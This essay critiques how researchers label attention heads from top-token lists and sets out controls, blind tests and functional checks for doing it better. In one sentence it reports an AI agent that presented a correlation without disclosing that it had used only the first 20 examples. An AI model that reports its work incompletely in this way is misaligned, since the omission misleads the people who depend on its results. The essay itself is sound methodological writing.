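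### How a vague label absorbs misfits

The verifier prompt also contains a list that supports two different labels. The list has 11 verb forms ("lost", "missed", "diminished", "undone", "vanished", "feared", "avoided", "forgotten", "disappeared", "fallen" and "removed") and four other tokens ("hopeless", "darkest", "suspic" and "unavoid"). The prompt accepts "verbs" as the label, but most people would probably notice first that the words are about loss.

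| Label | Tokens that fit | Tokens left over |
|---|---|---|
| Verbs | 11 of 15 (73%) | hopeless, darkest, suspic, unavoid |
| Loss | 9 of 15 (60%) | feared, avoided, hopeless, darkest, suspic, unavoid |
| Loss and misfortune | 12 of 15 (80%) | avoided, suspic, unavoid |

A direction for verbs should raise the scores of "walked" and "built", whereas a direction for loss should raise those of "absence" and "grief". The list alone isn't enough to tell which label is right. Widening "loss" to "loss and misfortune" moves the label from below the threshold to the top of it, although the tokens haven't changed.

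A fixed threshold rewards this kind of widening, because it ignores how many words a label could cover. Suppose a label is so broad that half of all tokens fit it. If the tokens in a list were drawn at random, 12 or more of 15 would fit about 1.8% of the time, which would be more than 860 of the 49,152 lists. For a narrow label that covers 5% of tokens, nine or more would fit less than once in 100 million lists. So nine tokens out of 15 can be far better evidence for a narrow label than 12 are for a broad one, yet only the broad label passes. (Real lists are more coherent than random draws, since similar words have similar vectors, so chance themes are more common than these figures suggest.)

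The same can happen when an analyst names a whole head. Head 15 of layer 22 is labelled "organisations and groups". Its second vector is about playing, its third mixes musicians, theatre and filmmakers, and its fifth is about organisations and teams. "Entertainment and sport" would cover these three about as well.

Recent work has the same problem. In *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, Miyashita (2026) applies the SVD to the output matrices of newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, and reads the top 20 tokens of each singular vector. One vector combines "auditor" with "evangel", "imperson", "Avatar", "vamp" and "sabot". Miyashita suggests that it encodes authority, legitimacy "and their subversion". Including "subversion" lets a token support the label whether it stands for authority or the opposite, so few words about people and their roles could count against it.

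Another vector in the same model has "Colours", "Ages", "Batteries", "Bench" and "Arms" among its top tokens. Miyashita describes these as nouns for attributes and categories, and says they correspond directly to the "is a" and "has a" relations in a method Miyashita published earlier. They may, but "capitalised nouns" describes the five words just as well, and someone who hadn't worked on those relations probably wouldn't think of them.

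Scoring coherence numerically removes only some of this freedom. Miyashita scores each list by the average cosine between the vectors of its top tokens. The list of attributes and categories scores 0.10, below the average of 0.14 for the model's first 30 vectors. In the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, a list of Korean characters scores 0.64, although Miyashita says the tokens share a script and not a meaning. The score measures how close the tokens' vectors are, and an analyst still has to decide what to call the tokens.

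### The charge of cherry-picking

Millidge and Black wrote that anyone who ran the code of a recent paper on neurons would quickly see that its headline results were "quite cherrypicked", because most neurons seemed to mix unrelated topics. They don't name the paper in their text, but they describe the method of Dar and colleagues.

The charge is plausible, given that Dar and colleagues chose by hand which heads to print. But Millidge and Black don't say how many neurons they looked at or how many were readable, so the charge rests on an impression. It also doesn't affect the parts of Dar and colleagues' paper that don't depend on reading lists of tokens. In one experiment, they used the vocabulary to translate weights from a model trained to classify film reviews into another model that had never been trained for the task. They reported the success rate even though it was low. The combined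 model classified reviews with 70% accuracy in 30% of cases.

Millidge and Black's claim that their results are reliable "without cherrypicking" is only partly true for the heads. Nearly all of their half-dozen examples come from layer 22, and they report that readability is highest in roughly layers 15 to 22. They don't say how they chose these heads or how many others they looked at.

In their favour, they show head 2, which is mostly unreadable, and head 3, which has no overall theme, and they point out the operating systems among head 8's places. Their tables list the vectors in order of singular value, so once they had picked a head, they couldn't leave out its bad vectors near the top. They were therefore choosing from something closer to 384 tables than 49,152 lists. For the MLPs, they argue that there is no obvious way to cherry-pick because the model has only 24 of them. This is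 a fair point about the full counts, but less so about the examples, since an author can still pick the best of the 24 layers.

Millidge and Black's main defence is the public notebook, where anyone can look up any head. Public code does help, and they found grounds for their own charge by running someone else's. But *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) explains why it isn't enough. The paper covers a different kind of explanation, which describes what change to an input would have changed a model's decision. It finds that cherry-picking can be impossible to tell from ordinary variation, even when outsiders know a lot about the procedure, and that reproducing a result doesn't rule out that alternatives were left out. Similarly, readers can use the notebook to confirm that head 10 looks as described, but not to find out how many heads Millidge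 and Black passed over.

Publishing the tables allowed a reader to catch a mistake. The post at first showed the same table for head 10, described as reading and writing, and for head 15, described as organisations. The authors had pasted it twice by accident, and they replaced the duplicate once the reader noticed. Until then, at least one of the two labels stood above another head's lists. Readers who didn't notice may have let the label influence how they interpreted the table.

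Their examples are good evidence that some late heads have a theme, but weak evidence that heads in general tend to specialise in one broad concept, because that depends on the heads they don't show.

### A rule for reporting labels

An analyst could limit both faults by following five steps:

1. Choose the heads before looking at any lists, by taking all of them or drawing them at random.
2. Fix the settings in advance: the number of tokens k, the side (read or write), the sign (one end or both), the vectors to read in each head, the token vectors to use, and how many tokens must fit a theme.
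3. Report how many lists were read and how many received a label, next to any examples.
4. Publish every list, including the ones without a label.
5. Write down each label, and some words that it rules out, before seeing any results on the head's behaviour.

For example, a report might state that the analyst drew 20 heads at random, read 15 tokens at each end of each head's first ten write directions, required at least 11 of the 15 to fit a label, and labelled 130 of the 400 lists. These numbers are invented, but real ones like them would let a reader judge an example from head 10 much better.

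Someone who already knows that a head matters for questions about countries will find countries in its lists more easily. This risk applies to the geography label for head L21H7 in Pythia. The fifth step is the main protection against such confirmation bias, because naming words that the label rules out makes it harder to widen the label later.

Recent guidance on interpretability supports most of these steps in general terms. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) recommend testing on random or complete slices of data and reporting failures. Their warning signs include hand-picked cases with no attempt at falsification and subjective human scoring as the main form of validation. They ask for preregistered automated tests, but caution that passing a checklist doesn't prove a study right. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts that researchers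 will restrict which explanations they consider, but argues that they should state the restriction so that readers can treat it as an assumption rather than a finding.

Automated studies also need to report how many examples they used. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes an AI agent that reported a correlation for a proposed mechanism without mentioning that it had used only the first 20 examples. A second system revealed the omission when it repeated the evaluation on the full dataset.

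According to *Reproducibility* (2025), AI research venues do not require researchers to register an analysis in advance. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), a study of the internal geometry of Google's Gemma, shows that it is feasible. Its author wrote down the hypotheses, thresholds and analysis before inspecting the measurements. The author revised the design once, to correct an error, before seeing any of the experiment's data, and recorded the change.

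Preregistration is harder to enforce for top-token lists than for most experiments. GPT-2's weights are public and printing its lists takes minutes, so an analyst could read the lists before registering a prediction, and nobody would know. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* concedes that dishonest researchers can always lie, but argues that a dated record makes lying riskier. Choosing the heads with a public random number would help more, as would using a newly released model whose lists nobody has had time to read.

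Under such rules, an analyst who finds a promising head by scrolling through a notebook can still publish it, together with the number of heads they scrolled past. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its framework, and *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* recommends only that researchers label such work as exploratory. These provisions address some researchers' worry that the rules would discourage the browsing that turns up interesting heads.

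## Comparison with random directions and blind judges

An analyst can measure how often a list looks coherent by chance with a null comparison, which applies the labelling procedure to directions that should carry no meaning. Suppose 75% of a head's lists have a clear theme. If only 5% of the lists from meaningless directions have one, themes are 15 times as common in the head, and training probably put them there. If 60% have one, themes are only 1.25 times as common, and finding one is very weak evidence that training put it there.

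The token lists from the head's directions and those from meaningless directions should differ only in what the head has learned. The token vectors, the number of tokens, the rule for signs, the threshold for a theme and the reader must be the same for both. The meaningless directions should also lie in the same parts of the residual stream as the head's directions, which is the hardest condition to meet.

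### The Gaussian control

Millidge and Black ran one null comparison in their 2022 post. They applied the method to matrices of random numbers from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and saw no semantic structure. This counts against the simplest worry, that people can find a theme in any 15 tokens. But they don't report how many lists they read, and they knew which ones were random.

The control is also weak because it removes both what the head learned and any relation between the directions and the arrangement of the token vectors. Related words have similar vectors, so differences of topic probably lie mostly in a limited number of dimensions. A trained head works with those vectors and may write mainly within those dimensions, even if it doesn't specialize in any topic. The singular vectors of a Gaussian matrix are equally likely to point in any direction.

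An example shows how much this matters. Suppose that differences of topic occupy 50 of the 1,024 dimensions but account for half of the variation among token vectors, and that the variation is even within each group of dimensions. If the total variation is 1 and a direction has a share a of its squared length in the topic dimensions, then

variance of token scores = a × 0.5/50 + (1 − a) × 0.5/974

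The first term comes from topic and the second from everything else. A direction drawn evenly from the whole space has a ≈ 0.05 on average, which makes the two terms equal, so topic explains half of the differences in score. A direction drawn to match the spread of the token vectors has a ≈ 0.5, and topic explains 95%. Neither direction depends on a head, but the second would probably give many more lists with a theme. A head can therefore give more lists with a theme than the Gaussian control without having learned a topic.

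### Stronger controls

Better controls keep more of the structure. These checks take little computing, so someone may have run the ones marked "None found" in the table without publishing the results.

| Control | What stays fixed | What a difference would show | Run on heads' token lists? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian matrix | Vocabulary and procedure | The head's directions are not arbitrary | Yes, by Millidge and Black |
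| Random rotation within the head's subspace | The space the head writes to | The SVD picks out more readable directions than others in that space | None found |
| Random mixture of token vectors | The spread of the token vectors | The head has themes beyond what the vocabulary supplies | None found |
| Vectors from other heads in the layer | The general effects of training | The theme belongs to this head | None found |
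| Untrained model | The architecture | Training produces the themes | None found |

For the rotation, an analyst multiplies the 1,024 × 64 matrix of write directions by a random 64 × 64 rotation, which gives new directions that span the same subspace. If their token lists are just as readable, readability is no longer evidence for the labels on individual singular vectors. A label for the whole head may still be right, because the theme could belong to the subspace. Franco and colleagues rotated the singular vectors of Pythia's QK matrices, but they measured how many terms made up an attention score and didn't read token lists.

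A random mixture multiplies every token's vector by its own random number and adds up the results:

v = a₁e₁ + a₂e₂ + … + aₙeₙ

If the multipliers are independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero, the mixtures vary most in the directions where the token vectors are largest and most numerous. Each mixture has to include many tokens, because one made from only the token "dog" would give a list such as "dog, dogs, puppy", which has a clear theme even though it doesn't come from a head.

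To test the last step of the procedure, in which an analyst names the whole head, one could take one vector from each of ten heads in layer 22 and present the ten token lists as if they came from a single head. If readers found an overall theme in these mixed sets as often as in sets from real heads, names such as "geography head" would have little support, even if each list was easy to interpret.

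An untrained model is a weak control when the lists are computed directly from the weights. If the token vectors are random too, "dog" and "puppy" are no longer close together, so a list can have a theme only by chance. If the analyst keeps the trained token vectors and randomises everything else, the OV matrix is a product of two random matrices. Its write directions are then equally likely to point anywhere, which repeats the Gaussian control. An untrained model is much more useful for methods that run text through the network, because the token vectors then carry their structure into the random layers.

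Molina's results allow an informal comparison. The same procedure gave nine labels in the last layer of GPT-2 small and none in layer 0, so it doesn't find themes everywhere. But the heads in both layers are trained, so the results don't show how often a meaningless direction would get a label.

### An illusion in BERT

Studies that interpret a direction by finding the texts that activate it most have found that meaningless directions can get good explanations. None of these studies tested the top-token lists of attention heads, but they show how badly readers can misjudge meaning when nobody has measured how often random directions seem meaningful.

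In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) compared individual neurons in BERT's final layer with random directions in the same space. They collected the ten highest-scoring sentences for each neuron and direction, and also drew sets of ten sentences at random. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set. They knew which collection of texts the sentences came from, but not whether the sentences were top-scoring or random.

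| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Only one found a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Random directions looked as meaningful as neurons. On average, the patterns covered 6.9 of the ten sentences for random directions and 6.8 for neurons. The results for random sentences rule out the explanation that the annotators saw patterns everywhere, but the last column shows the risk of labeling alone. Individually, the annotators found a pattern in about a third of the random sets, and only requiring both to agree reduced this to 14%.

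The patterns also changed with the source of the text. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a collection of online questions were about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with dates, and those from novels had neither feature. Neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across four collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together. The sentences farthest along any direction are likely to come from one cluster, and so to resemble one another even if the direction doesn't represent any concept.

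Token vectors also form clusters, so the same could happen to a top-token list. The Gaussian control suggests that it happens less, but the two studies used different standards. A pattern in BERT needed to appear in only three of ten sentences, a much lower threshold than Millidge and Black's for readable directions. Also, no one judged the Gaussian lists blind.

### Random models and random directions

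More recent studies replace the human annotators with a language model, which reads the texts that most activate a direction and writes a description. In a second prompt, a language model uses the description to predict which other texts activate the direction, and the accuracy of these predictions is the score.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of each model and of several versions of it with random weights. One was the model before training. Another had new random numbers in every matrix, with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and a third kept the trained token vectors and randomised the rest. For each autoencoder, they sampled 100 latents (its candidate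 features) and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write and test their descriptions.

The scores for trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in the smaller ones. Scores were near chance only in another control, which replaced each token's vector in the trained model with new noise every time the token occurred. The scoring procedure can therefore reject descriptions. Random models score highly because their layers still respond consistently to the same word, which is easy to describe.

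Some of the descriptions from random models were plausible but wrong. One latent's three strongest examples all contained the token "Stark": one from Starkville, one from the name of a lighting company and one from the film character Tony Stark. The Llama model described the latent as responding to nouns for people or entities that possess something or have authority over it. Another latent responded to "small", and its description mentioned adjectives of size.

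Heap and colleagues could still tell the models apart by how many different tokens each latent responded to. In random models, most of a latent's activity fell on one or a few tokens, while in trained models it spread over more tokens in later layers. Some latents in trained models responded to many different words and still kept a high score. This suggests counting the distinct words in a token list before looking for a theme.

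In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder. Each latent has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, the direction it adds to the reconstruction. In one version, the decoder vectors stayed at their random starting values. In a "soft-frozen" version, they could change, but each had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value. A third version froze the encoder vectors instead.

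The main tests used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. For each of 200 latents, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description and then used it to classify 100 passages, half of which activated the latent. The fully trained autoencoder averaged 0.90 and the soft-frozen one about 0.87, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The researchers also tested whether editing latents could change one fact about a word without changing others, for example changing Paris's country to Japan while keeping its language as French. The soft-frozen version scored 0.73 and the trained one 0.72.

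These results are less damaging than they first appear. The soft-frozen directions are not fully random, since a cosine of 0.8 with the random start leaves 36% of the squared length free. For example, a vector made of 0.8 of its random start and 0.6 of a true feature at right angles to it meets the limit and has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature. This freedom explains only part of the result, because the editing score was still 0.68 when the researchers tightened the limit to 0.95. But the description score depends on when a latent is active, and the encoder in the soft-frozen version could still train freely. When the encoder vectors were frozen, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

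Korznikov and colleagues also report that the trained versions did significantly better in 20 of 30 comparisons on fact editing and in 21 of 30 on predicting a concept from a single latent. They say they are criticizing the tests, not autoencoders in general.

Their choice of random directions is relevant to the Gaussian control. They drew some evenly from the whole space and others to match the spread of the model's real internal vectors. For the fully frozen decoder, the matched directions explained 57% of the variance in those vectors, compared with 43% for the evenly drawn ones. Matching raised the score for predicting a concept only from 0.67 to 0.69 and made no clear difference to the editing score. It is unknown how much matching would improve a top-token list, but a control that draws directions evenly may well be too easy to beat.

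### Automated interpretation of every head

In September 2026, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, applied automated interpretation to the singular vectors of attention heads. They covered all 512 heads of Llama 3.2-1B. For each head, they took the top three singular vectors on both sides of the QK matrix and on both sides of the OV matrix, and treated the two signs of each vector as separate directions. This gives

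512 heads × 3 terms × 4 vectors × 2 signs = 12,288 directions

They searched five million tokens of text for the passages that most activated each direction. They used the 16 strongest passages to write the description, then tested it on 28 others, eight that activated the direction and 20 that did not. Unlike reading top tokens, this method uses the model's internal vectors on real text.

The main example is head 25 in layer 11. In its second QK term, the destination side responds to words about festivals, especially Christmas, and the source side responds to months, holidays and seasonal events. Two read directions of its OV matrix concern Christmas and Halloween. Another QK term has descriptions about places and abbreviations, so a name like "holiday head" would describe only part of what the head does. The published table has 12 descriptions, about one for every thousand directions, with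 scores from 0.67 to 1.00. The researchers used AI to help find suitable examples. None of the 12 describes a write direction, although most head labels are based on write directions.

The score is F1, which combines how many active passages the description finds with how many of its picks are right:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

The paper reports a score of 0.143 for random prediction. But with eight active and 20 inactive passages, a coin flip would typically produce four hits, ten false alarms and four misses, for an F1 of about 0.36. Answering "active" every time would give 0.44. A score of 0.3 would therefore be no better than guessing, although it is about twice the paper's baseline. The best examples score far above all of these.

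Many directions scored zero, which means the description led to no correct picks. Cho and colleagues suggest that these directions may represent abstract or functional properties that a tool based on the literal wording of passages can't describe. This is possible, since some heads have no topic.

They also call it "invalid" to treat the high scores as proof of meaning, because Heap and colleagues and Korznikov and colleagues had shown that automated interpretation can produce plausible descriptions for random features. This is unusually candid, but if a high score isn't evidence for meaning and a zero isn't evidence against it, the scores can't settle whether singular vectors are worth interpreting. Running the same procedure on randomly rotated directions from the same heads would make the scores informative, since any difference between the two sets would count as evidence.

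Instead, the researchers rely on an ablation and on the argument that singular vectors are special directions of the weights. In a text that mentions Halloween before "pumpkin", head 25 gives a high attention score from "pumpkin" back to "Halloween". When the researchers set the singular value of the second QK term to zero, that score fell. This change removes the term's contribution from every attention score, so any score to which the term contributed positively must fall, and the drop doesn't by itself confirm the holiday description. It does show that the term mattered for this pair of words, which fits the description and couldn't have been established from the singular value alone. The paper shows similar cases for a few other heads. It reports no effect on the model's output, so the test supports only a claim about where the head attends.

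### Word intrusion

Researchers who study topic models already have a blind test for lists of words. A topic model is a statistical model that sorts the vocabulary of a document collection into topics, and analysts see each topic as a list of its most probable words. They used to name topics by reading these lists, which carried the same risks as naming heads. One reader of the 2022 post noticed that its tables looked similar to these lists and suggested borrowing methods from topic-model research.

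*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) introduced the word intrusion test. A judge sees five of a topic's top words and one intruder, in random order, and picks the word that doesn't belong. The intruder is improbable in that topic but probable in another, so that it doesn't stand out just for being rare. Most judges find the intruder if the list has a theme, but if it has none they guess, and about one in six is right. The paper also found that topic models that were better at predicting unseen documents sometimes had less coherent topics.

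The test removes much of the freedom described in the previous section. The judge doesn't propose a label, so can't widen one, and doesn't need to know which head or layer a list comes from or whether it is a control. The lists that Molina printed for the last layer of GPT-2 small have three tokens each. Adding an intruder from another head's lists to each one gives a small version of the test with four choices.

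| Head and label | Tokens shown to the judge | Intruder |
|---|---|---|
| 3, jobs and industries | cows, Romney, USDA, Dairy | Romney |
| 2, places | Jinn, Grammy, í, Texans | Grammy |
| 1, gender words | woman, Grammy, Woman, woman | Grammy |

In the first row, nearly everyone would probably pick "Romney". In the second, many would pick "í" because it is the only entry that isn't a word, so this list would fail. The third row is too easy because the list contains only one word in several forms, so any judge can see which token is different. An analyst should merge such variants first and use longer lists.

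If ten judges guessed independently among four tokens, six or more would be right only about 2% of the time. But real judges don't guess independently, and may all be drawn to the same odd-looking token. The intruder should therefore match the other tokens in form, such as capitalisation and whether they are whole words or fragments. Judges should also do the same test on lists from the null directions, mixed in with the real ones. If they found the intruder in 80% of trials for a head and 70% for random mixtures of token vectors (invented numbers), most of the coherence of the head's lists would come from the vocabulary.

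The same design could test the label given to a whole head. A judge would see four lists from one head and one from another head in the same layer, and pick the list that doesn't belong. For head 10 of layer 22, this would show whether judges who have never seen the label "reading and writing" still group its lists together.

Topic-model researchers also use an automatic score, pointwise mutual information, which measures whether words occur together more often than chance:

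PMI = log [ p(both words) / (p(first word) × p(second word)) ]

If "cows" and "dairy" each appear in 1% of passages and both appear in 0.2%, they occur together 20 times as often as independent words would, and their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is about 3.0 with natural logarithms. Averaging the PMI over all pairs in a list gives a score for the list. This score depends on a separate body of text, while the cosine between token vectors, which Miyashita used, depends on the model's geometry. The PMI score works poorly for fragments such as "autical", which have no useful counts as separate words.

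A list that passes any of these tests has a theme that people recognise or that appears in texts, but the head may not use that theme. A direction copied from the vector for "dog" would easily pass word intrusion even if no head ever wrote along it, and a real head's "dog" direction could pass however rarely the head used it. Failing a test is also inconclusive, because a head can copy tokens without its lists having a theme.

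## Tests of whether a label describes what a head does

To test whether a label describes what a head does, an analyst has to compare the label with evidence other than the token lists. This evidence could be the head's activity on text, a set of answers chosen beforehand, or the change in the model's output when a direction is removed.

### Three claims in one label

The name "geography head" can mean that the head responds to place names, that it raises the scores of place names, or that it is active in texts about places. Each meaning concerns a different part of the formula for what one term of the OV matrix adds at destination i:

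contribution = s × [Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (r·xⱼ)] × w

The read claim is about r·xⱼ, the match between the read direction and the vectors the head receives. The write claim is about w and its effect on token scores. The activity claim is about the whole bracketed expression, which is large only where the head attends to positions whose vectors match the read direction.

A head can read one kind of token, write another, and be active only in some contexts. Suppose that after "She moved to France and learned to speak", a head attends to "France" and raises the score of "French". It reads countries, writes languages, and is active only when a language name is likely to come next. An analyst would call it a "language head" after seeing only its write directions, or a "country head" after seeing only its read directions. Neither list of top tokens would show that the head does not attend to "France" in most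 other sentences.

### Comparing tokens with activity

*Information Flow Routes* compares what heads write with when they are active, using the language model Llama 2-7B. The method runs the model once on a text and measures how much each component contributes to the vectors it helps to build. If a vector y is a sum of several parts, the importance of a part z depends on

proximity(z, y) = max(‖y‖ − ‖z − y‖, 0)

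where ‖ ‖ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. For y = (4, 2), the part (3, 1) has a proximity of 6 − 2 = 4 and the part (1, 1) has 6 − 4 = 2, so their shares of the importance are two thirds and one third.

The researchers averaged these shares over web text, computer code, arithmetic and sentences in several languages. Some heads that hardly mattered on general web text were important for code, and different ones were important for languages other than English. The researchers examined the top tokens of the write directions for four such heads. Head 17 in layer 19 is active on code, and one of its directions promotes forms of "return" while another promotes "function", "junit" and "API". Head 25 in layer 17 is also active on code, and its lists contain Java, Android, Apple products and variable names such as "userId". The researchers conclude that the heads' tokens are consistent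 with the text on which the heads are active.

The agreement is less clear for head 17 in layer 13, which is most active on non-English text. In one of its lists, at least five of the ten tokens concern Australia, including "Queensland" and "Sydney". Another list has fragments of "Philippines", "Indonesia" and "Malaysia". Someone who saw only these lists would probably call it a geography head. Both descriptions could be true, since what a head writes is separate from when it is active. But the comparison has no rule for what would count as disagreement, so a good deal of mismatch can still pass as agreement. The published lists also skip some directions, and for head 17 in layer 19 they include only those numbered 4 and 6.

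In a simple blind test, judges could sort the token lists of 20 heads, half of them active on code and half on non-English text, into those two groups. A judge who guessed independently for each head would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time.

Even a perfect result would not establish what a head reads. For example, a head that writes code words might be responding to brackets or indentation, which code words usually follow. The importance measure also reflects the size of a head's contribution, so a head can score highly without changing the model's prediction.

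### Starting from text

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) start from the text instead of the weights. They built a tool at Anthropic that shows where a head attends across a large collection of documents, and they describe heads from the company's model Claude Haiku 3.5.

A common score for finding induction heads counts only attention based on an exact earlier copy of the current token. Luger and colleagues found that this score works for heads in early layers, which often copy literally, but misses later heads that match more loosely. In a poem, one such head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" doesn't appear earlier. The researchers split the attention score into contributions from pairs of features, using features from a separately trained model. The strongest pair matched an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a line break after an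 "ee" sound. The head then copies the line break. The QK matrix does all the rhyme matching, so top-token lists for the OV matrix couldn't reveal it.

Text examples can also suggest a rule that is too broad. The model splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, such as "1" and "776", and an early head attends from the later token to the earlier one. The examples were consistent with the head doing this for the whole range, but when the researchers tried every year in a fixed prompt, it attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. The same head also joins the pieces of long words and attends from one line break to a previous one, so a name based on years would cover only one of its three behaviours.

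Another head seems to respond to geography. On real text, the tokens with the highest average attention are mostly places, both among the destinations and among the sources. To find out what the head does with places, Luger and colleagues generated 185 sentences that each list five cities as being in one country, although one city is foreign. The head attended from the country's name to the foreign city more than to any of the other four 98% of the time, compared with 20% if it had no preference.

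The head's weights produce this behaviour. In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its own cities have an average cosine of 0.17. After the query and key weights transform them, the average is −0.47, compared with about 0.01 for a country and cities in other countries. (All three averages are taken after subtracting what the countries or the cities have in common.) The label "geography" therefore identifies the right topic but doesn't describe what the head does, which is to attend less to places that belong together.

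Even this better description covers only part of the head's behaviour, as the researchers acknowledge. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated word "a", with a weight of 0.87. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. When they substituted each of the other 51 African countries, the median weight was 0.27. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to the position of "a", so the vector there represented a country that the token didn't name. Some of the head's other examples had nothing to do with places.

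These tests give strong evidence about where a head attends, especially when they use sentences written to prove a guess wrong. They don't test the claim about what the head writes, because a head can attend to a foreign city without changing the model's next word.

### Choosing the function first

An analyst can reverse the usual order by choosing a function and writing down the right answers before looking at the heads. For the function "country to capital", the answers would pair "France" with "Paris" and "Japan" with "Tokyo". The analyst multiplies each country's vector by a head's OV matrix, applies the unembedding, and checks whether the right capital ranks first. The head's score is the share of pairs it gets right.

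*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) develops this idea into a general framework called MAPS, which uses only a model's weights to score every head on a predefined operation. MAPS recovered heads that earlier research had linked to specific operations, which is a useful check on the method, and it found further heads for similar operations. It can also start from a head and infer its main operations. In that case, the description again comes after the evidence, so it needs a separate test.

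A search for "antonym heads" scored heads on one relation, using 54 pairs of opposites such as "hot" and "cold", or 108 words in total. For each head in 13 models, it passed each word's vector through the head's OV matrix and the unembedding, then took the highest-scoring of the 108 words as the head's answer. The best head in Pythia-1b returned the listed antonym a little over 60% of the time. Random guesses would be right about 0.9% of the time, so picking the best of many heads can't explain the result. Some of the errors were reasonable, such as "soft" for "loud", where the answer key had "quiet".

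Fixing the answers before testing a head limits confirmation bias because the head can then fail the test. Once "cold" is the answer for "hot", an analyst can't accept "warm" by widening the label to "temperature". The score also counts every miss. However, the analyst still chooses the relation and word pairs, and the score can't reveal a function that nobody thought to test. In the antonym search, a person still judged by eye whether each of the 13 models had an antonym head, and found one in 11.

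A head could also score well without representing opposites. Opposites tend to have similar vectors, and the list contained few other related words, so a head that promotes words similar to its input but suppresses the input itself would get a high score. This may be happening in Pythia-2.8b, where one high-scoring head lowered the score of the input word. Adding "warm" and "boiling" to the list would help test this, since a head that merely promotes words similar to "hot" should often rank them above "cold".

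The score combines the read and write claims, but it doesn't test activity. To test that, the antonym search used a text made of antonym pairs. It replaced the output of one head at a time with that head's average output and measured how much worse the model predicted the second word of each pair. The head with the highest score from the weights had the largest effect in two of the four models tested, but the other two models relied more on a different head.

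A single singular vector can't pass this kind of test at all. For an input vector e, one term of the OV matrix produces the token scores

s (r·e) × Uw

where U is the unembedding. The input affects only the number in front, so the tokens always come out in the order given by Uw, or in the reverse order if r·e is negative. One term can therefore return at most two different top words, and at most two of the 108 antonyms. A relation such as "opposite of" needs many terms working together. An analyst who labels the vectors one by one may find themes such as temperature and size in a head whose function is to turn words into their opposites.

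### Removing one direction

Millidge and Black tested a label by changing the model's weights. They removed a "fire" vector, which amounts to subtracting one term from the matrix:

W′ = W − s w rᵀ

One experiment compared the change in the score for "fire" with the changes after removing other vectors, and found the opposite effect for "ice". The comparison with other vectors checks whether any damage to the matrix would lower the score for "fire".

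The result for "ice" is not fully independent of the result for "fire". In the earlier example with five tokens, the head wrote 8 units of a direction on which "fire" scores 2.2 and "ice" scores −1.6. Removing that direction changes "fire" by −8 × 2.2 = −17.6 and "ice" by −8 × −1.6 = +12.8. If two tokens are at opposite ends of a write direction, removing it moves them in opposite directions unless later layers counteract the effect. The experiment therefore adds evidence that the model uses the direction on the tested prompts and that later layers don't cancel its effect. It supports the write claim but does little to distinguish the labels "fire", "heat" and "burning", which all lead to much the same prediction.

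Some write directions affect later heads more than they affect token scores. Merullo and colleagues showed that heads communicate through specific singular directions. If an earlier head writes w and a later head has the read direction r′, the signal between them is proportional to r′·w. For such a direction, the later head's behaviour is a better test of the write claim than token scores are.

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, traced such signals in GPT-2 small. They used 256 prompts for indirect object identification, the same task as in the prompt about Simon and Andrew, where the model has to name the person who receives something. Whenever a head put more than half of its attention on one earlier position, they split the attention score into its 64 QK terms and set aside the largest group of terms whose sum was zero or less. This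 usually left 20 terms or fewer, and often only two or three. They then calculated how much each earlier head had written along the remaining directions.

The researchers started from three heads known to supply the name and worked backward. The most frequent connections joined 21 heads. An earlier study of the task had identified 16 heads that could have appeared among them, and 11 did. That study used a different method, so the overlap is some evidence that the directions carry real signals. The other ten heads could be new discoveries or errors.

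To test individual connections, Franco and Crovella subtracted or doubled the part of an earlier head's output that lay along the later head's chosen directions. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of randomly chosen singular vectors from the later head. With a few exceptions, subtracting the chosen part reduced the lead of the right name over the wrong one, and doubling it increased the lead. When they changed only the later head's input, the new input usually had a cosine above 0.999 with the original, and its length changed by less than 1%, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the effects.

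They also found some evidence for a label on the read side of attention. For head 9 in layer 9, they took 12 source-side directions that the head used often and measured how much of each token's vector lay along them. This amount cleanly separated names from other words, so "name" is a fair description of what the directions detect as a group in these prompts. But the prompts came from only 15 templates, and we can't tell from them whether the directions would also respond to cities, companies or other capitalised words.

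### Learned masks over singular directions

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, searched for the directions that matter in a task without using their token lists. They applied the SVD to the attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small and gave each term a mask, a number m between 0 and 1. Training left the model's weights unchanged and adjusted only the masks, to minimise

KL(original predictions, masked predictions) + λ × sum of the masks

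The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero if the two sets of predictions are the same. The other part of the formula penalises high masks, so a direction keeps a high mask only if lowering it would change the predictions.

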